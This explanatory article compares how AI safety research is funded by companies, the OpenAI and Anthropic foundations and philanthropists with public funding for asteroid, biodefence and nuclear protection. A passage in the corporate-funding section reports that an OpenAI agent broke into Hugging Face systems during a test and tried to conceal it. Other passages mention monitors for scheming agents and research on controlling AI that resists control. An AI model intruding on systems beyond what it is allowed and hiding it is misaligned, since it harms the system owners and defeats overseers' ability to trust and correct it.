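# How AI safety is funded, compared with state programmes against other catastrophes

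## How protection against catastrophes is paid for

AI safety is research, testing and oversight to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The companies that build the systems pay for most of it, a few philanthropists pay for much of the rest, and government institutes work on small budgets. By contrast, taxpayers fund the search for dangerous asteroids, the laboratories and stockpiles of biodefence, and most of the security for uranium and plutonium that could be used in a bomb. The funding structure of such work means who pays for it, how the money arrives and who can stop the funding.

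### Public goods and externalities

Economists usually explain the state's role in paying for this protection with the idea of a public good. They call a good public if its provider cannot exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the everyday example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting.

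That gives Sally a reason to let Bob pay. The same entry gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and that Bob and Sally each value at 100. If they split the bill, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same is true for her. So neither pays, and they go without the station even though both would have gained from splitting the bill. This is the free-rider problem, which John Stuart Mill described in 1848 using the example of lighthouses. He argued that because nobody could collect a toll from passing ships, nobody would build a lighthouse out of self-interest unless the state repaid them from a compulsory levy. *Public Goods and the Tragedy of the Commons*, a textbook chapter from Macmillan, applies this reasoning to asteroids and concludes that people would probably never be able to buy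 deflection in a market, even if everyone came to believe in the danger.

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it. The standard example is factory smoke that reaches neighbours who never bought the factory's products. Externalities tend to make protection scarce, because its benefits also reach people who did not pay for it, and hazards plentiful, because part of the harm falls on strangers.

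Countries free-ride on one another too, and no world government can tax them. How much they free-ride depends on the kind of protection. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* (*Resources*), imagines a massive asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful deflection would save everyone, so a single country would have enough reason to pay for it alone. Smallpox eradication needed every country, because any that failed to isolate its last cases could have kept the virus alive. The success of climate policy depends on everyone's combined emissions, and Barrett considers it the hardest of these goods to supply. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a study that the US Congress ordered, also describes asteroids as a global threat that one nation could address alone.

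When one nation's effort is enough, every nation has more reason to wait for another to make it, and possibly none will. The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) reports experiments in which the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison found that free-riding could be worse for public goods of this kind. They also found that people contributed more to all kinds of public good than simple theory predicts.

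AI safety only partly fits the definition of a public good. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions reliably, so a company can earn back some of what it spends on reliability, but it cannot easily sell a slightly lower chance of disaster for everyone. A safety method is also not a public good while a company keeps it secret, because the company can exclude other developers from using it. Publishing the method opens it to all of them. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) treat the fit as an open question and look to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons.

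### Where the danger comes from

Some catastrophic risks are natural, such as asteroids, while others come from states, which made nuclear weapons, or from companies. Companies build and run most of the world's oil rigs and chemical plants, many of its nuclear power stations and nearly all of its advanced AI systems. Biological risk has several possible origins, since a pandemic could begin with a wild animal, a laboratory accident, a state weapons programme or a terrorist group.

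Human-made dangers now look larger than natural ones. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century. Ord attributes roughly ten percentage points of that to AI whose goals diverge from human ones and three to engineered pandemics. These figures are judgements and are not calculated from a record of past cases.

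The cause of a catastrophe affects funding because it determines whom a government can charge. In 2013 an asteroid roughly 20 metres across exploded over Russia, damaging thousands of buildings and injuring as many as 1,500 people, and there was nobody to charge for the damage. After an oil spill, a government can charge the company responsible, and a legislature can also make the whole industry pay in advance. Nuclear weapons are made by the state itself, so it would have to charge itself.

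Charging in advance is especially useful when the harm could be enormous. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible loss grows beyond that amount. The Australian Treasury lecture describes the resulting imbalance in frontier technology, where firms and states take much of the gain and bear a fraction of the possible loss.

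Asteroid defence is therefore an imperfect comparison for AI safety. It shows how a government pays for protection when nobody else can, but it is poor evidence of what happens when the maker of a hazard is rich, profits from it and employs many of the people who understand it best. No firm loses money when an astronomer publishes an asteroid's orbit. Astronomers can also finish, or nearly finish, cataloguing the asteroids of a given size, whereas AI developers keep releasing new systems. Nuclear power is a closer parallel in terms of who could pay.

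### Five routes for a dollar

Money for protection can come from a legislature's appropriation, an industry levy, a company's own budget, a philanthropist's grant or an international pooled fund. Different people control each source, and some programmes draw on more than one.

The US Congress funds public protection against catastrophes through two kinds of law. An authorisation creates a programme, gives an agency its duties and often sets how much Congress may spend on them. An appropriation allows the agency to sign contracts and draw money from the Treasury, usually for a single year. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, dates the formal separation of the two to a House rule of 1837 and a Senate rule of 1850. Members of the House had complained that long debates over new laws were delaying the spending bills.

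An authorisation does not itself provide any money. Congress can also appropriate money without one, because the separation between authorisation and appropriation rests on the rules of the two chambers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) therefore lists the enacted appropriation, the administration's request and the proposed authorisation as separate amounts in its budget tables for NASA, the US space agency.

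A legal duty to guard against a catastrophe can come without new money, as the US asteroid search shows. In a 2005 authorisation act, Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. In 2010 the National Research Council found that the administration had requested no new funds for the task and Congress had appropriated none. The United States was then spending about $4 million a year on the search, out of NASA's existing budget, and the council concluded that NASA could not meet the 2020 deadline.

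The sums have since grown. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids. NASA drafted the request, and the White House adjusted it and sent it to Congress. The appropriations committees of both chambers could then raise, cut or remove the funding. They raised the telescope's funding to $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. Once the president had signed the bill, NASA could commit the money to its contractors.

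Federal funding can also stop if Congress doesn't act. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that the twelve annual spending bills were still unfinished and that federal funding would expire on 11 December. A lapse would be the third of the year. The most likely way to avoid it was another stopgap law, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels and so does little for a programme that is due to expand.

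Whether the president can stop money that Congress has already appropriated is in dispute. Under the Impoundment Control Act, the administration may hold funds back for 45 days while Congress considers cancelling them, and must release them if Congress does not act. In September 2026 President Trump announced such a cancellation with five days of the fiscal year left, so that the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) put the amount at $810 million, for health, education and other programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, holds in *Impoundment Control Act* that agencies must get the money while there is still time to spend it. But the president did the same in 2025 with $4.9 billion of foreign aid, and the Supreme Court declined to block it (Freking,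 *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, 2026). That ruling was preliminary and relied on the president's authority over foreign affairs, so it may not apply to domestic programmes.

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry to pay for its oversight or for the damage it may cause. The operator of a nuclear power station, for example, owes the levy by law and recovers what it can through the price of electricity. A legislature decides who must pay, and either sets the rate or leaves that to the regulator. The operator can lobby for a lower charge, but it cannot withhold payment over an inspector's report it dislikes, which is much of the appeal of a levy. In the United States, Congress also keeps some control, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects fees from the plants it oversees but needs an annual appropriation before it can spend.

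Company executives divide money from customers or investors among products, research and safety, and they can change the split next quarter without a public vote. Law sometimes limits their freedom to do this. A nuclear operator that skimps on required safety work can lose its licence, whereas AI companies largely decide for themselves how much to spend on safety. The Australian Treasury lecture gives a reason to expect them to spend too little, which is that spending on capability brings private gains while the gains from safety go largely to other people.

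Philanthropic funding comes from private fortunes, often held in shares. The donor gives money to a foundation or a grantmaking organisation, whose staff choose a recipient and agree a purpose and a period. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, works this way, mainly with money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Donors do not need a legislature's consent, so they can fund work on a problem years before it has political support. They can also withdraw without anyone's consent. A grantee usually keeps what it has already received but has no right to a renewal, and a fall in the value of the donor's shares can shrink the next round of grants, however good the work is. Where donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income, the public bears part of the cost but has no say in who receives the money.

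Pooled funds collect money from several governments or donors and spend it under common rules, normally through a board on which the contributors have seats. A government's payment may be an assessed contribution, which it owes under an agreed formula, or a voluntary gift. Either way, a national legislature has usually had to provide the money first, so it can be held up at home before it reaches the fund, even when a treaty requires the payment. The foreign aid in the 2025 Supreme Court case included money for peacekeeping operations, CBS News reported.

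### Independence, stability and adequacy

These arrangements can be compared on three tests. The first is independence, meaning whether the recipient can publish findings that hurt the funder. *Defending Planet Earth* met this test when it told Congress, which had ordered the study, that Congress had not paid for its own mandate. Evidence of independence has to come from cases like this, where the funder had something to lose. An astronomer's report of a new asteroid is not such evidence, because it embarrasses nobody.

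Funding is stable when the money arrives as planned. A small budget that arrives every year can be more stable than a large one that depends on a December vote.

Adequacy, or whether anyone is paying for the necessary work, is the hardest to judge because it has to be measured against a target. The 2005 act set one for asteroids, requiring that a given percentage of those above a given size be found by a given date. Without such a target, the debate is about how much a society should pay to avoid something rare. The National Research Council committee cited an estimate that impacts kill slightly under 100 people a year, averaged over a very long period, though a single strike could do far more damage. The committee compared the spending to an insurance premium and left political leaders to decide how large it should be. AI safety has no agreed target, though economists have modelled how much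 society underspends on it.

The table shows who pays the largest share in each field. Smaller payers exist in all of them.

| Field | Origin of the risk | Main payer | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | Nature | Governments, above all the United States through NASA | Appropriation |
| Biodefence | Nature, states, laboratories, terrorists | National governments | Appropriation |
| Nuclear material security | Mainly states | Governments that hold the material, with some foreign help | Appropriation, with some pooled funds |
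| Nuclear power safety | Companies and state-owned utilities | Plant operators and, through prices, their customers | Company budget, with levies for the regulator |
| AI safety | Companies | AI companies, followed by philanthropists | Company budget and grants |

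## Money from AI companies and their shareholders

AI companies spend most of their safety money on salaries and computing power for their own researchers. They give much smaller sums to outside researchers as grants, and some also give outsiders free or cheap use of their products. More recently, the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff and founders have set aside or promised stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars for good causes. Little of that has reached anyone yet, and the owners intend a large part of it for purposes other than AI safety.

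### Safety teams inside the companies

An in-house safety team tries to provoke dangerous behaviour in a model before release, trains the model to avoid it, and builds tools to monitor the model after release. The team needs people and computing power, and computing power is often harder to get. The chips used for safety experiments could instead train the next model or serve paying customers, and the company's executives decide who gets them.

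AI companies have good practical reasons to do safety research in-house. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model deceives its users needs that model, preferably before release, and may need enough computing power to retrain altered copies of it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do such research and that independent researchers often find it difficult. A company can also apply its results immediately. If its safety team finds that a training method teaches a model to cheat, colleagues can change the method before the next training run, whereas an outside group has to publish the finding and hope that developers act on it.

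OpenAI does not extend this argument to all safety research. In the same statement, it concedes that labs have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, and it wants outsiders to pursue theoretical ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. The companies also create part of their own advantage by limiting outsiders' access to their newest models. An astronomer needs nobody's permission to look at an asteroid, and a nuclear inspector has a legal right to enter the plant. The argument therefore shows that safety researchers need access to the models, but not that the company must also control their budget.

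The law does little to stop executives from cutting their company's safety budget. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. Neither law sets a minimum for safety staff, spending or computing power. A company that cut its safety team too far might struggle to meet these duties, but it could cut a lot before that happened.

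Company law gives directors little reason to resist a cut to safety spending that would please investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, who are often paid partly in shares. Anthropic tried to reduce this pressure by organising itself as a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form lets directors pursue a public mission and the interests of people the company affects, alongside profit for stockholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes this balancing as a requirement. But the requirement does not set any particular level of safety spending. A board that halved the safety team could maintain that it had balanced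 the interests as required, and only stockholders could challenge it in court.

Anthropic's other safeguard is a trust that is meant to be independent, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust generally elects the majority of the board, so it could replace directors who underfund safety work. Its shares carry no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. On those matters, the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. He also thinks the company understates to investors the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

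Safety work at Anthropic is limited by the share of the company's computing power that safety researchers may use, not by lack of money. The company decides that share internally. Mowshowitz puts its cash at about $131 billion before its share sale in November 2026, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

### Why nobody has an audited total

No audited total for in-house safety spending exists. US accounting rules require a listed company to report what it spends on research and development, but not to break it down by purpose. OpenAI writes that it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research, but gives no figure. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI risks, writes that AI companies are investing "substantial resources" in model safety, also without giving a figure.

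An auditor measuring a company's spending on AI safety would first have to decide what counts. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Filters that block help with cyberattacks protect the public and also protect the company from lawsuits. OpenAI argues that responsible development needs a lot of safety work that is closely integrated with building the models. This is sensible engineering, but it makes safety spending very hard to separate from other development spending. The same company could report a large total under a broad definition and a small fraction of it under a strict one.

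A company that delays a model for safety may lose sales, a cost that no budget lists. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what it had done. In August OpenAI said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The sales lost to such a delay could exceed the whole cost of a company's safety team.

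### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

The words "to date" fixed the amount of computing power at its 2023 level, so the team's share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more chips. OpenAI did not publish the amount or a schedule for providing it, so nobody outside the company could check whether the team was getting it.

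Both leaders resigned in May 2024, less than a year into the planned four, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups, where the research continued without reserved computing power. OpenAI had made the promise in a public announcement, without a contract that outsiders could enforce.

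The shortfall at OpenAI became public only after resignations and leaks, whereas the National Research Council could use public budgets to establish that Congress had not funded its own asteroid target.

### Grants to outside researchers

Cash grants are easier to count, and they are small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in late 2023 they helped set up the AI Safety Fund for independent research. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the total as more than $10 million. That includes gifts from philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, so the companies' own share is smaller. By comparison, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), or about $10 million every three hours.

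The fund chose its second group of grantees, 11 organisations, from more than 100 proposals and gave them a little over $5 million in total. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect whether an AI agent is scheming, using only its outward behaviour. Another, SecureBio, tests whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, stressed in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that Meridian administered the fund independently. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum then took over management. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects and announced no new contributions alongside that plan.

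Companies also pay into a government-run fund. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total reached £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power. OpenAI states that its grant does not influence the selection process and only allows the institute to support more proposals that experts have already reviewed. This is better for researchers than a grant directly from the company, though the company still decides whether to contribute again.

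Anthropic's fellowships offer independent safety researchers mentoring and computing power as well as funding, and the researchers typically publish their findings, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). Google's programmes for students and fellows cover a much wider range of AI topics, so counting all of Google's spending on them as safety funding would overstate the total.

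A company that has signed a grant agreement normally has to pay the agreed amount, but the recipient has no more right to a renewal than a philanthropist's grantee has.

### Free and subsidised tools

In September 2026 OpenAI said it would provide $1 billion to help defend critical services against cyberattacks. That figure is a hundred times the size of the AI Safety Fund, but The Straits Times describes it as subsidised access to OpenAI's cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. The offer starts with American water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, and OpenAI plans to extend it to partner countries.

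A utility may find this very useful, but can't use it to hire an engineer or buy a competitor's product. The stated value is also hard to compare with a cash grant. If OpenAI counts the tools at the price it charges customers, that value could be much higher than the cost of supplying them. Some recipients may also later become paying customers.

The purpose is also different. Helping a water company repair its software before an AI-assisted attack reduces severe harm from advanced AI, so it fits a broad definition of AI safety, but it would not help anyone find out whether a model is deceiving its developers. Adding the $1 billion to the money for research on AI models would greatly overstate how much that research receives.

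Free access to models and computing power is more directly useful to safety researchers than cash, since they might otherwise spend much of a grant on it. It is also easier to withdraw, because the company runs the servers and sets the terms of use. Unless the company has signed a contract, it can end access during a project.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest sums are in shares. The table gives the value of each holding or promise, using the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) and the Anthropic figures that Canelakes collected in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). All four values change with share prices and they are from different dates, so adding them would not give a meaningful total.

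| Source | Value | Who can reduce or delay the giving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on 23 November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Staff and Anthropic, until the shares reach a charity |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the November offer price | Each founder |

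The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, kept a 26 per cent stake and the power to appoint the company's board when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). At the end of that year, its holdings were $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. This made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

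The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held. Nearly all of this went to local groups rather than to AI safety. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million for 208 community organisations, which could spend the money as they wished. Few of them worked mainly on technology, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*.

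Giving rose sharply in 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, the board's chair, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs, AI risks and community programmes. 凤凰网 reported that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments in eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars.

The part for AI risks is much smaller. Zaremba wrote in 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, with more to follow. The programme covers four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, securing critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba does not give the share for model safety, the area closest to the work of the in-house teams. He writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended primarily on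 solving the technical problem of alignment, whereas the Foundation now regards this as one part of what is needed.

The OpenAI Foundation has still been hiring staff to make these grants. In *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, it advertised for a "founding grantmaker" to investigate possible recipients and make recommendations to the board. The officer would also help grantees use "AI resources" that the Foundation provides, so some of its support will be in kind. The Foundation says that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined its board in September 2026. That may help the model safety programme, although the board has several other programmes to consider.

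The Foundation has also committed a combined $25 billion to AI resilience and life sciences. It has not said how it will divide the money, and the radio station WDBO noted that it announced no time frame. The board could therefore meet the commitment while spending most of the money on curing diseases, or while spreading it over 30 years.

Charity law would do little to stop the board from moving money away from AI safety. Directors of an American charity must use its assets for its charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can take them to court if they do not. But the Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Alzheimer's research and help for local newspapers both plausibly fall within that.

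### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own fund in October 2026 and contributed 846.8 million shares to it, 5 per cent of the company as of 30 June on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares not yet issued. Canelakes reports that the board may, but need not, add another 2 per cent each time Anthropic's value rises by half of a set baseline. With the November offer price of $83 a share as the baseline, the board could first do so at about $124.50.

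The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says this form lets it make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. It also leaves Anthropic in control. An American private foundation generally has to pay out about 5 per cent of its investment assets each year, which on $74 billion would be $3.7 billion. A company's subsidiary has no such duty, and Anthropic has not announced a timetable for distributing the money. It has promised to publish more about how the fund will be governed, and those rules could restrict what it does with the money, but for now outsiders have little more than its stated intentions to go on.

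One of those intentions is to keep the fund out of politics. Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country, but this does not apply to the company's other money. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. Canelakes counts that donation as policy spending, not charity.

Anthropic has not decided who will receive money from the fund, but it has indicated that AI safety is not the main purpose. Olson reports that Anthropic will continue its research on AI safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, within the company, and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. Anthropic has mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use. The fund could therefore pay out for years without adding much to the money available for independent safety research. The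 company could still choose to support such research, and even 1 per cent of the fund would be about $740 million.

### Pledges by staff and founders

Anthropic's employees may prove a more important source of money for AI safety than the fund. About half of them take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to charity. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch, cited by Canelakes, estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company's match would add roughly $53 billion.

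Olson notes that some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Its donors have supported AI safety for years, so some of the employees' money will probably go there too. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, because early holders agreed not to trade for a period after the company went public.

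Some shares sit in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Neither the employee nor Anthropic can take back a gift to such a fund, so this is the most secure of the share-based money. However, the law sets no minimum annual payout for these accounts, so the donor can get the tax deduction immediately and leave the money there for many years.

The founders' pledge is larger and much less certain. All seven have promised to give away 80 per cent of their personal stakes. In the S-1 filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presented the pledge in January 2026 mainly as a response to the concentration of wealth that AI could bring. The founders could fulfil it by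 giving to reduce inequality instead of to AI safety.

The founders could keep the pledge without losing control of the company. Sataua explains that each of them keeps a say over the special voting share as long as they retain 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they held when Anthropic went public. They also face the longest wait before they can sell, up to a year from 18 November 2026, though they may be able to sell some shares after about six months.

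## Money from philanthropists

Most of the Anthropic shares promised to charity have not yet reached a charity, so today's philanthropic funding for AI safety comes mainly from older fortunes, especially one that began at Facebook. One organisation, Coefficient Giving, distributes at least half of that funding.

### The main donors

In 2011, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched what is now Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has given $7 billion to all causes, most of it from their fortune, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). It also directs money for other donors, who supplied over $200 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

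Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The funder expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. A commitment can cover several years, so the amount grantees spend rises more slowly than these totals.

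Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises rich people on where to give, so its money comes from many donors. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also makes for-profit investments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 to give away the money of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Schmidt Sciences spends the fortune of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and his wife Wendy, mainly on academic research.

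The best overall survey is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grant platform, updates regularly. The table is based on it and gives amounts in millions of dollars. Longview's high figure comes from the bulletin's July 2026 edition.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, low | 2026, high | Basis for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Its own published forecast |
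| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 130 | 250 | Published plan; outside estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 350 | Target on a withdrawn web page; outside estimate |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 30 | 100 | Repeat of 2025; published ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | 60 | 100 | Raised by August; target for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 64 | Published recommendations |
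| Lightcone Commons | Not yet founded | 45 | 50 | Organisers' forecasts |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 25 | 40 | Outside estimate; private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 20 | Repeat of 2025; outside estimate |

Even the published figures cover different things. Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two public grant lists, which omit some large grants. One of the lists also covers global catastrophes other than AI. Longview directed more than $75 million in 2025 across AI and its other causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total also includes some work outside AI, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share at 86 per cent.

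Several smaller funds specialise in individuals and new projects. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, nearly all of it in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give $5 million to $6 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to $150,000, but its giving fell to $1.2 million in 2025 and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). In September the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to another fund, which supports young organisations and individuals at any stage of their careers.

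Adding these funds up would count some money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, so the same dollar could appear in both totals, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences also paid into the AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund. Manifund judges that such overlaps do not change the overall picture much.

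### How a grant is made

The largest funders mostly look for recipients themselves, which puts people they have never heard of at a disadvantage. Macroscopic does not answer most unsolicited proposals, and Astralis does not accept them. At Coefficient Giving, an investigator typically needs active approval from only one other person, so decisions can be very quick. It approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

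Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million for an open call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which listed 21 research areas. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. Stronger applicants then supplied a research plan, a timeline and a budget. Open Philanthropy expected to decide most small grants after a short video call and to discuss larger ones further. It aimed to reach a decision in about two months. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and projects would last from six months to two years.

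Organisations with a track record tend to get more money for longer. Coefficient recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might resist it. Its largest AI safety grant, though, was $160 million to a new organisation, Resolution. BlueDot makes rapid grants that average about $3,000, and decides on them in five days.

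Grants also differ in how freely the recipient can spend them. A restricted grant pays for an agreed project, so the donor knows what the money will fund, but the recipient may be unable to redirect it if the research turns out differently than expected. An unrestricted grant, or general support, can also pay for rent, a reserve or a new idea. Nearly all the grants listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) are for general support, though in many cases this support is for one named project inside a larger charity.

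### Combining several people's judgements

Part-time evaluators, called recommenders, advise the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants. They use a procedure called the S-process, short for "simulation process", which works as follows:

1. An applicant fills in a form and normally first wins a Speculation Grant, a quick award from one of about 40 people who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give. Winning one guarantees consideration in the next round.
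2. The funders choose between four and twelve recommenders, who read the applications.
3. For each application that they evaluate, recommenders draw a curve. It represents how much good the next dollar would do after the project has already received a given sum.
4. The recommenders discuss their differences and redraw their curves.
5. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, according to how far they trust each one's judgement. These determine how much money each recommender directs.
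6. Software goes round the recommenders in turn and assigns a small slice of each one's money to the project whose next dollar that person values most. The funders can then change the result, and they have the final say, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

Suppose a recommender directs $300,000 and likes two projects. She values the first dollar to project A at 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. For project B, the value starts at 5 points and falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. Project A gets the first $200,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 5 points. After that, the next dollar is worth the same to either project and its value falls at the same rate for both, so they split the remaining $100,000 equally. A ends up with $250,000 and B with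 $50,000.

A project can therefore do well with one enthusiastic supporter, even if everyone else is indifferent. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, was recommended for $1,607,000. All but $46,000 came from the three recommenders on one specialist panel. FAR.AI, a technical research organisation, got most of its $919,000 from a simulated recommender that averages everybody's curves, which suggests broader but milder support.

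In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round complained that applicants wait five months after the deadline for a decision, that the software had many bugs, and that the job took far longer than the promised 30 hours. The recommender estimated that the grants probably achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. A member of the organising team replied that Speculation Grants exist to get money out faster, and that more than $8 million of them had been approved in April and May.

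Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, announced a rival version in July 2026. In *Lightcone Commons*, he describes a platform that any approved donor can join without committing money in advance. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. They must pay within two months of fixing their allocations or lose the right to take part again. The platform and its evaluators together charge a 5 per cent fee. By 1 November, the platform had not published a list of grants from its first round.

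### What donors can do, and what they can't

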